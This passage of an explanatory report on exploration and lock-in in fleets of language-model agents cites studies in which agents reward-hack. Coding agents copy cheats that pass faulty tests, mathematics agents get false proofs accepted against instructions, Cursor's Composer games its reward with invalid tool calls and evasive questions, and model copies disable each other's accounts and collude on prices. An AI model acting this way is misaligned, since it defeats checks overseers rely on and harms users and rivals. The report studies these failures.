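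Agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than others, so that comparison could exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record at random. A single accepted cheat raised the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%, compared with a record containing no cheats. GPT-4.1 agents cheated 9% of the time without a planted cheat and 86% with one, while for GPT-5.6 Terra the figures were 17% and 58%. Luna's rate was high even with no cheat to copy because a sentence in the instructions told agents that passing the visible tests meant acceptance.

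Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the spread: agents take an "accepted" label as permission, and the code shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the code and copy the method.

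Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, even with the planted cheater present. Whether a bad practice spreads evidently depends heavily on the task.

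What an agent does after seeing a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but this may not hold for related models or other settings. Vaid reports in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In the same study, small models that had learned to cheat passed the habit to stronger ones through code and shared memory.

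Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted. A warning from a second teammate reduced cheating further. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

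### A hundred mathematics agents

Vaid planted most of the first cheats, but cheating began on its own in a Google DeepMind study by Paglieri and colleagues, which Clark describes in *Import AI 472*. A hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems under instructions not to cheat. Whenever the automatic checker accepted a proof, the system added it to a library that all the agents could read.

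The group solved 37 problems correctly in about an hour. Then one agent discovered that the checker would accept fake proofs. Others found its submissions in the library, and 27 minutes later the group had got fake proofs accepted for all 34 remaining problems.

About 9% of the agents used the trick readily and another 5% used it after hesitating, while 24% objected and 62% never noticed it. Some of those who hesitated gave in after seeing the checker accept false proofs, or after cheating agents repeatedly beat them to a problem they were trying to solve honestly. The objectors told other agents and filed reports, but nobody monitored the reports during the run, and the objectors could not remove false proofs from the library.

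This run also shows how cheating can end exploration. Problems came off the list once a proof was accepted, so each false proof that was accepted stopped the whole group from working on that problem. Most of the affected agents had not copied anyone. A single run shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### What the agents shared and who checked it

| Fleet | What agents could see | How results were checked | Outcome |
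|---|---|---|---|
| Research agents (Wen and colleagues) | Findings and code | Scores on hidden answers, with some gaming | Good results, but few kinds of idea when all started alike |
| Flaw-finding agents (Anthropic) | Findings and reviews | Other agents confirmed that each flaw was real and new | Steady discoveries and specialisation |
| Puzzle-game teams (Park and colleagues) | Results, failures and approaches | The game showed whether a level was complete | More games finished than by independent agents |
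| Programming teams (Vaid) | Code, often with a verdict | One test was wrong | Cheating spread in most models |
| Mathematics agents (Clark's account) | Accepted proofs | The checker accepted false proofs | Work stopped on 34 unsolved problems |

A reliable check makes copying safer, because whatever spreads at least works, but it doesn't keep a group exploring. The research agents had a fairly good check, and those that started alike still converged on a few families of methods. The groups that stayed varied had some other reason to differ, such as assigned roles, a rule against duplicate approaches or a task that rewarded only new findings.

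When the check on results is unreliable, thorough sharing does harm because it spreads a false success to every agent as quickly as a real one. Even scores that are accurate on average can mislead a fleet that shares a leaderboard. If 150 equally good methods each get a slightly noisy score, the top one will appear about 2.6 standard errors better than it is, and every agent will see that one first. Retesting the leader on fresh data before others adopt it would remove this error. Vaid similarly recommends marking code submissions as accepted only after they pass tests that the agents can't see.

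## Do many copies of one model count as many learners?

In models of human groups, each person usually has private evidence, a personal stake in the outcome and independent luck. Copies of one language model share their weights and often their instructions. A fleet of 100 copies may therefore produce far fewer than 100 independent judgements. However, copies that share a goal have less reason to leave exploration to one another.

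### The effective number of opinions

Suppose *n* agents answer the same questions, each is right with probability *p*, and any two agents' errors have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if one agent's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make mistakes together. The share of agents who are right then has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

For independent agents, the variance would simply be *p*(1 − *p*) divided by their number. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, the correlated group is therefore only as reliable as a smaller independent group of size

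$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If 100 agents have a correlation *r* of 0.3, the effective number of independent agents is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Ten such agents are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are still equivalent to only 3.3, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

This number measures the value of a group's average or vote. It is a poorer guide to exploration, where one agent that behaves differently may be enough. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of trying a neglected option. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tries it is about three in 100,000. If a single shared draw decides for all of them 30% of the time, the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.3, and the chance that nobody tries the option rises to 27%. But the correlation is also 0.3 if each agent separately has a 55% chance of following a shared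 draw and otherwise decides for itself. In that case some agents will almost always decide for themselves, and the chance that nobody tries the option is only 0.9%. A developer who wants to know whether a fleet will explore has to count what the agents try, as well as measure how often they are wrong together.

### How closely language models agree

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

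All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Any group's errors correlate because some questions are harder than others, but this explained at most about an eighth of the lost accuracy on these pairs. Kohli's comparable effective number for people was 5.8. That comparison probably favours people, because the majority answer of 100 people defined what was correct. The models may also have shared a different standard for contradiction, since half of their unanimous errors were pairs they wrongly labelled as contradictions.

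Forecasting errors are even more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5. However, the human figures come from other research. An event that nobody expected gives every forecaster a similar error, so the gap might be smaller if people and models answered the same questions.

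In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 different models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. In a larger set of 349 models, pairs from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so using better models may not make their errors more independent. Copies of one model probably have more in common than these different models did.

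How copies behave when many answers would be acceptable is more relevant to exploration. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a disease. They ran each request 50 times in separate conversations and calculated how often two copies gave the same answer. They also put the questions to 301 people. Some participants could earn a reward by matching an unseen partner, and others by differing from one.

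| What the task rewarded | Two people agreed | Two copies agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Matching the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differing from the partner | 4% | 27% |

When asked 50 times to name any valid example of something, Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer than two different answers per question on average. A similar number of people gave almost 19 between them. Two different models agreed less often than two copies of the same model, but more often than two people.

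Researchers disagree about how similar models are in longer, more creative answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to a range of open-ended prompts. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average, so different models often wrote nearly the same thing. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the earlier paper's similarity threshold. Same-prompt pairs overall passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was real.

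In a new test of 15 recent models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, though, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Neither paper collected human answers for comparison. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) did, and found that different people's first ideas varied much more than those of a model with default instructions.

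### Copying or a common cause

Agents can make the same choice because they saw one another's choices or because they would have made it anyway. Anthropic gives several examples in which the cause is hard to determine. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at once, and 18 of them created a code branch (a separate line of work in a repository) called "mvp-game-loop". They had little opportunity to copy the name, so a common cause seems much more likely.

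In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code. These agents could communicate, so copying might have contributed. Their shared choices also led to similar failures. In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Copying within a run can't explain why the same title appeared in separate runs.

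Researchers can distinguish the two causes by running a matched population in which agents cannot observe each other and everything else is the same, like the solo groups that Jha and colleagues used. If two isolated agents choose the same option 50% of the time and two connected agents do so 60% of the time, observation accounts for 10 percentage points of the agreement. Anthropic reports no such control for the ray tracers and compilers.

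Repeated runs of the connected group can also help distinguish copying from a common cause. When copying is the main cause of agreement, members of each group can agree with one another while different groups settle on different options, as separate groups of listeners in the Music Lab experiment settled on different hit songs. A common cause pushes every group towards the same option.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports both patterns. Up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy read all the others' answers before revising. In one control condition, each copy reread its own answer, and in the other it read an equal amount of text about unrelated questions. The controls matter because a second attempt can change an answer even when the agent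 learns nothing from its peers.

On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies gave about six effectively different answers in the controls but only 1.8 in debate, so reading peers' answers caused much of the agreement. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before reading any peers' answers, so copying could hardly reduce variety further. The variety in the arithmetic controls was less useful than the count of six suggests, because much of it came from different wrong numbers and the copies still tended to fail on the same problems.

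A model can also narrow its ideas without interacting with other agents. Kong, Lai and colleagues, in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic or goal. The vocabulary kept growing, but the conversations stayed close in meaning to their starting points, and separate conversations stayed similar to one another. One model responding only to its own earlier text showed a similar pattern. Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length, covered a wider range of ideas. Agents at work receive test results and other outside information that these conversations lacked, so they may not narrow in the same way.

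Which remedy can work depends on why the agents choose alike. Delaying access to other agents' results can reduce copying, but it won't help if the copies would have chosen alike anyway, in which case they need different starting points.

### Whether copies free-ride

Copies with one shared goal have no selfish reason to wait for others to explore. In Manso and Pourbabaee's two-agent example, a copy that counted the benefit to both agents would run the second test instead of waiting.

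But sharing weights doesn't give copies a shared goal, because their goals also depend on their instructions and rewards. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different language, without telling it about the others. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them, disabled one another's accounts, and wrote scripts to stop competing processes. The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most of these conflicts ended by force or never ended with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while 98% ended in a truce with Mythos 5.

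Agents that work for different users could have a milder conflict of interest. Suppose an agent must choose a code library for a customer, and an unproven library has a small chance of being better than the proven one. Trying it might help thousands of later agents but will probably delay this customer's work. An agent that puts its own customer first will choose the proven library, just as a self-interested learner would. Jha and colleagues studied this kind of situation, in which each agent earned a reward only for its own task.

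Separate rewards don't always stop copies from cooperating. When Anthropic had copies compete as shops, each trying to maximize its own profit, they colluded on prices almost immediately, and they still matched prices when they couldn't communicate directly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players do best as a group if they cooperate, agents adopted the same strategy and all stopped cooperating at the same time. Similar reasoning can therefore help copies coordinate, or lead them all to make the same bad choice. A direct test of free-riding would compare how often identical copies explore when they share a reward and when each has its own.

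Copies of a model may fail to choose different answers even when their interests are perfectly aligned. In the version of Ballestero and colleagues' game that rewarded different answers, both players won or lost together, yet copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time. The models often wrote that they should choose something obscure, but two copies can choose the same obscure answer. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference. The results varied by model: Gemma 3 27B matched itself 93% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 11%.

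### When identical agents run identical trials

If agents follow the same fixed rule on the same data, they all make the same choice, however much they want the group to succeed. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, show how wasteful this can be. (Concurrent reinforcement learning studies agents that learn at the same time in the same environment and share their data.)

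In one of their simulations, each agent chose one of ten routes and learned its payoff only at the end. The agents expected the same payoff from every route but were slightly more uncertain about some than others. Agents using upper confidence bounds, the optimistic rule behind UCB1, all chose the most uncertain route until enough results had come in, then all moved to the next one. Other agents each drew random numbers that led them to different routes from the start. With 100 agents, the randomized method achieved the same average regret per agent as the optimistic method with 100,000.

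Dimakopoulou and Van Roy call their method seed sampling. Each agent receives its own random seed, which it keeps throughout. In the simplest case, agent *k* values an arm at

$$\hat{\mu}_k=\mu+\sigma z_k$$

Here μ is the estimate based on everyone's data, σ is the uncertainty in that estimate, and *z*ₖ is the agent's own random number for that arm, drawn from a standard bell curve. Each agent picks the arm with the highest value.

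Suppose a well-tested arm has an estimate of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and a neglected arm has an estimate of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Greedy agents would all ignore the neglected arm. With separate seeds, about 16 agents in 100 would value it more highly and try it. If their results left the estimate at 0.5 but reduced its uncertainty to 0.03, only about three agents in 1,000 would still prefer it. Separate seeds therefore make agents disagree when they have little evidence, and have less effect as evidence accumulates.

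Keeping the same seed matters when a test takes several steps. In another simulation, agents started in the middle of a line, with a large reward at one end and a large loss at the other, but didn't know which was which. Agents that drew new random numbers at every step kept turning back and rarely reached either end. Agents with fixed seeds kept going until one reached an end, and the others could then change direction if necessary. On a more complex route-finding problem, total regret was 191% higher with new draws at every step than with fixed seeds, and 50% higher with the optimistic rule.

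Later work extended the idea to larger problems. In *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy had each agent add its own fixed noise to the shared record of rewards before learning from it. Agents with the same record then reach different conclusions, and the method also works with neural networks. In *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025), Chen, Bai and colleagues proved that the upper limit on regret per agent for a related method falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. With 100 agents, each one's limit is about a tenth of a lone agent's.

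Seed sampling assumes that agents have the same goal. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it also assumes they face identical environments. Agents with different customers may meet neither condition.

Identical trials still have some value when results are noisy. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) analyses *m* agents that always pull the same one of *K* arms, using a shared random draw. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on each agent's regret over *T* rounds is

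$$\sqrt{\frac{KT}{m}}+K$$

The first term falls as agents are added because every round produces *m* results for the chosen arm, and the noise averages out. The second doesn't fall, since the group still tries only one arm per round. Ten agents who always move together need 25 rounds to try 25 arms once, while ten who split up need three. If repeating an arm always gives the same result, as when agents run the same program on the same test, the nine extra trials in each round provide no information.

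Language-model agents can use a rough equivalent of a random seed. In one set-up in *String Seed of Thought* (2025), each request includes a different random string and an instruction to use it for any random choice. Ballestero and colleagues reduced unwanted matches by having models list many valid answers and then pick one at random. The one-sentence instruction to start from random squares, used by He and colleagues, worked in a similar way. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), models trained with random prefixes produced varied answers even when they always chose the most likely next word, but the researchers could not explain why.

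A random string's influence doesn't automatically shrink as evidence accumulates, so an agent told to be random may reject a well-tested method as readily as an uncertain one. To get the full benefit of seed sampling, a developer would have to supply estimates of uncertainty or have a separate program choose.

### What can serve as a private signal

Different random seeds make agents try different things, but a seed contains no evidence about the options, unlike the private signals in models of information cascades. An agent gets evidence only when it tries an option and sees the result.

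*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that agents can't gain evidence by talking to each other if their separate information adds nothing to what they all know, as is the case for copies with identical information. Talking may still help by giving them more opportunity to think, but independent attempts do that too. In 14 earlier comparisons that *PACE* analyses, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

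Giving copies different personas is an easy way to vary what they suggest. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that adding even a simple persona greatly increased the range of opinions, and that using more personas helped more than describing each in more detail. When the researchers randomly split 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the opinion types in each group appeared in no other group. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* found that ordinary personas produced more varied ideas than deliberately creative ones.

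Personas seem to add less variety to judgements. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), 1,200 agents with 24 different personas rated the mood of city images. Agents with the same persona were very consistent, but economic status and personality made only modest differences, and gender and politics made hardly any. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues found that agents with detailed human profiles still clustered into a few types, and that adding more profiles didn't solve this. Personas may therefore help in choosing which option to test first, but a vote among them lacks the separate experience that different people would bring.

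Different models differ in their training as well as their instructions. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, mixing model families was the only change that lowered the correlation enough to raise the maximum number of independent answers. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Both studies used mainly small models, and a lot of correlation can remain even across seven families, as it did among Kohli's nine judges.

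Different tools and contexts can give copies actual evidence. One copy might have a customer's error reports, another the results of a speed test and a third access to a security scanner. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments because their contexts will differ. But agents also have to pass on what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence for a four-way choice among copies of an open model, their debates reached the right answer less often than random guessing would have.

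## Can whoever updates the model undo lock-in?

The developer of a fleet can collect every agent's results and then change what all the agents do, so at each update the fleet is more like a single learner than a group. A single learner has nobody to free-ride on and can use everything it has observed, but it can still be greedy, choosing the option that looks best so far instead of exploring others.

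### What pooling the results cures

A developer whose logs contain each agent's observations can add up the evidence that an information cascade hides. (If the logs record only which option each agent picked, the developer knows no more than the next person in the queue.)

Pooling also changes who bears the losses from exploration. Like the planner in Slivkins's example, a developer who cares about the fleet's total reward will order a test whenever the other agents gain more from it than the agent that runs it loses. Competing developers might still wait for one another to run tests.

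But pooling can't supply results that nobody collected. A central update can even remove the protection that sparse links gave the doctors in Zollman's model. Updating on pooled results works like a fully connected network, so one run of bad results can turn the whole fleet away from an option at once.

According to Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, agents that pool their data must do three things to explore well: adapt as new data arrive, stick with a test that takes several steps, and divide the possibilities among themselves. In a simulation by Dimakopoulou and colleagues where agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, groups that didn't do all three improved slowly or not at all as more agents were added. Agents whose weights and instructions stay fixed between updates can't adapt during that time unless they share a record of their results.

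### Ten results against ten thousand

Suppose agents can use either of two tools for a common task. Tool A succeeds 60% of the time and tool B 70%, but nobody knows these rates. B succeeded in only four of its first ten trials, so the agents dropped it. A tool with a 70% success rate will have four or fewer successes in ten trials about 5% of the time. The logs now hold 10,000 trials of A, with 6,000 successes, and only the original ten trials of B.

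A developer who updates greedily compares 60% with 40% and makes every agent use A. The next 10,000 tasks add 10,000 results for A and none for B. The margin of error for A falls from about 1.0 to 0.7 percentage points, while the estimate for B does not change. Every later update makes the same choice, based on more data about A. The failure that Banihashem and colleagues (2023) proved for greedy crowds applies equally to this developer.

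An exploring update allows for the uncertainty that remains after ten trials. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. If all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 10% chance that B is better than A, so Thompson sampling would give B about a tenth of the next tasks. UCB1 would explore more, giving B every task at first. It would go back to A after roughly 300 trials if B kept succeeding only 40% of the time.

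The developer could also order a fixed test that gives B a random 200 of the next 10,000 tasks. If B succeeds 40% of the time, the fleet loses 40 successes during the test. If B succeeds 70% of the time, the fleet can switch and gain 1,000 successes in every later batch of 10,000. Averaged over all the success rates still possible for B after the first ten trials, the loss is about 37 successes and the gain is up to 63 in each later batch. The gains therefore soon exceed the loss, unless a new tool is about to replace both.

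Choosing the tasks at random matters because even large logs can mislead. The agents may have tried B only on tasks where A had already failed. Four successes in ten might then be an excellent result, but the developer couldn't tell by comparing B's average with A's.

### What one developer's logs left out

In practice, a developer may train the model on users' reactions instead of comparing averages. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor does this for a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model behaves partly at random, and training makes the suggestions that users accept more likely and the ones they reject less likely. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected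 reward for showing it is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should show it whenever *p* is above 25%.

When the model doesn't show a suggestion, nobody learns whether the user would have accepted it, so a type of suggestion that the model never shows is in the same position as tool B. Random behaviour prevents this, but training tends to reduce that randomness as it reinforces what works. In the simplest version of the method, training pushes the model towards an option in proportion to how often the model already picks it. If two tools succeed 60% and 70% of the time, the average push towards the better one is about 250 times as strong when the model picks it for half of its tasks as when it picks it for one in 1,000.

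A large fleet can make up for this with volume. Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a behaviour that appears in one request in 10,000 would produce 40,000 results daily. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Training seems to have removed mainly suggestions that users didn't want. We can't tell from these figures whether users would have liked something that neither version suggested.

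Cursor's later work on its coding model, Composer, shows how gaps in the logs can distort training. Jackson and colleagues report that they originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

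Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling sharply, and the logs would have held less and less evidence about when a risky edit is worth making. The episode is encouraging in one respect, because the developers were monitoring what the model did as well as how much reward it earned, so they noticed the fall and changed the reward.

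### How training can narrow the options

Even a developer who wants to explore needs a model that still produces alternatives. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety different stages of training remove. They used Olmo 3, a family of fairly small open models whose developers released a copy from each stage. For every prompt, they drew 16 answers and measured how much these differed in meaning. The table shows the average change over 15 tasks, in percentage points of the original model's variety.

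| Stage | Version trained to reason first | Version trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, caused little of the loss of variety on average. When the developers applied it directly to the original model, 93% of the variety remained. It removed more where one solution dominated, as on a set of school mathematics problems, where it removed 37% of the original variety from the direct-answer version.

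The examples used in the first stage seem to have mattered more. The reasoning version learned from answers by only two other models. The direct-answer version started from that narrowed model and learned from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so training can at least partly widen a model's range again. Telling the reasoning version to answer without reasoning didn't help, so the loss was in the weights.

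Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the fall on one set of programming tasks, but 83% on a test of following instructions. The narrower models were also often better. Their stories beat the original model's in over 97% of comparisons. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept their variety but solved 49% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for the reasoning version. Karouzos and colleagues studied the wording and meaning of answers, so a fleet's choice of tools or research methods might narrow more or less than this.

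Standard tests may not reveal the change. Developers often use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a single problem, this equals

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. A model that knows one method and succeeds with it half the time gets the same score as a model that uses five methods and succeeds with each on a tenth of its attempts. If the one method stops working, the first model has nothing left.

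Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found this blind spot in practice in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained a small model on school mathematics, either with a common form of reinforcement learning or on its own shortest correct answers. One method raised variety and the other lowered it, on all three measures and in every repetition, yet neither consistently scored better with 8 or 32 attempts. With a single attempt, the model whose correct solutions were least varied clearly scored best, so a developer who chose which version to release by its first-try score would have picked the least varied one.

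### Training on what the fleet produced

Training on a model's own outputs can remove rare options by chance alone. Suppose agents use a method in 1% of their work, and the developer trains the next version on 100 random examples of that work. The chance that none of the examples contains the method is 37%. The next version may then never use it, in which case later examples won't contain it either. Using a larger sample or keeping the original training data makes this unlikely. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues in which repeated training on generated text gradually eliminated rare outputs.

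The fleet's outputs also create a risk of counting evidence twice. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analyse a setting in which a language model and *N* − 1 users learn from each other. Each user keeps gathering independent evidence about some quantity. The model gives each user's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. Neither side corrects for its own earlier influence on the other's belief.

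A piece of evidence that starts in the model reaches every user and comes back with its total weight multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the echo fades and everyone eventually learns the truth. The group locks in a false belief when

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

because old evidence then grows exponentially with each round trip, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't catch up. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough. The condition is less demanding than it looks for a large group, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more of them.

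The evidence from real use is weaker. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. In all three cases with enough data, their main measure of the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of the model. Other measures gave mixed results, and on some the variety of messages to one model rose over the year. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six estimates were negative but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred.

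A developer can avoid the double counting by separating test results from opinions. Each time an agent observes B failing on a task, that is new evidence, but an agent's statement that A is the better tool may only repeat what the agents learned from the previous version of the model.

Training a model to be more varied does not reliably undo lock-in. Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to keep conversations between language models from narrowing, and none worked reliably. Reinforcement learning for variety made separate conversations more different, but only because each turned into its own repetitive nonsense. Setting the models' randomness to the maximum greatly increased their vocabulary but reduced the range of meanings. The same methods might work better on tasks where test results can expose nonsense.

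### Tests, rollbacks and several versions at once

Random trials are the most direct way to get missing evidence, and a developer can decide exactly how many to run. Banihashem and colleagues (2026) showed that users' own experiments are no substitute. However, whoever gets the worse tool in a trial is worse off, and some tasks are too important for that.

The developer could compare the two tools without risk to any customer by running both on 1,000 held-out tasks, which are tasks kept out of training. The developer would have to make the agents use tool B, because a new version that always picks A would produce no data on B, however many tests it takes. Held-out tasks may also differ from real work. Jackson and colleagues found that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer.

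A staggered update goes to part of the fleet first, leaving the rest as a comparison group. Cursor compared versions of Composer in this way. With the new version, the agent's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A developer needs about 37,000 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 61%, but only about 350 to detect a rise to 70%. If both parts of the fleet use the same forum, agents on the old version may copy those on the new one, which would make the comparison understate the difference.

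Rolling back to an earlier version can restore variety that training has removed, because the old weights still produce it, but the fleet loses any improvements made since. It doesn't help if the lock-in began before that version. A developer who goes back one version still has only ten trials of tool B. If the agents also use a shared record, the habits stored there will survive unless the developer rolls back the record too.

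Running several versions at once can keep different options in use, as small communities do in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. This is most useful when the best option may change. But some users will get a worse version, and different models still make many of the same mistakes. The versions may also become more alike if the developer trains them all on pooled results. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work, which could preserve differences because each version would serve different needs.

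Updates needn't be frequent for this to work. Bandit theory shows that a learner can keep regret growing at close to the lowest possible rate while changing its plan only about log log *T* times, where *T* is the number of choices. For a million choices, that is only a handful of changes. But each plan must include enough exploration to inform the next one, so even updating every five hours won't prevent lock-in if every update is greedy.

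### Getting agents to explore by choosing what they see

A developer can tell its own agents to test an option. But agents that put their own customers first may be reluctant, and other companies' agents needn't obey. In work on incentivized exploration, economists have studied how a planner can still get people to explore by controlling the information those people see.

The field began with a 2014 paper by Kremer, Mansour and Perry. In its model, people choose in turn, and a planner sees all the results. The planner recommends an option to each person but can't enforce it, as *Economic Recommendation Systems* (2015) explains. The people know how the planner makes recommendations but don't see the earlier results.

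*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) gives an example based on this approach. Each option always pays the same amount. Option 1's fixed payoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Option 2 has a 40% chance of always paying 1, and otherwise always pays nothing. The first person takes option 1, which they expect to pay 0.5.

If everyone could see the result, the second person would try option 2 only if option 1 had paid less than 0.4. Otherwise nobody would ever try it, and there is a 24% chance that the group would miss a better option for good. The planner does better by saying less:

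- If option 1 paid less than 0.799, the planner recommends option 2 to the second person. All this person can infer is that option 1 pays 0.3995 on average in such cases. That is slightly less than the 0.4 they expect from option 2, so they follow the advice.
- If option 1 paid 0.799 or more, the planner lets the second person take it and recommends option 2 to the third person instead. The third person would also get this advice if the second had tried option 2 and received 1. They can't tell which has happened, but on average option 2 pays them about 0.18 more, so they follow the advice too.

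After three people, the planner knows both payoffs and can direct everyone else to the better option. Later people receive 0.70 on average, compared with about 0.63 if everyone had seen everything.

Kremer and colleagues found the best policy for two options with fixed payoffs, according to *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2018), and later work extended the approach to random payoffs. However, the approach is demanding because people have to trust the planner, reason correctly about its rule, and accept advice without evidence.

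*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that shows people real results instead. Before anyone chooses an option, the planner decides whose results each person will see, so it can't pick out results that favour one option. Anyone who sees another person's result also sees everything that person saw. People can therefore take the results at face value, and the method works even if they are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic.

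In the simplest version, the first people to arrive are split into many separate groups, and each person sees only the earlier results from their own group. Everyone in a group is greedy, but luck differs between groups. Some groups get bad results with the first option and turn to the second, so together the groups test both. Everyone who arrives later sees all the results.

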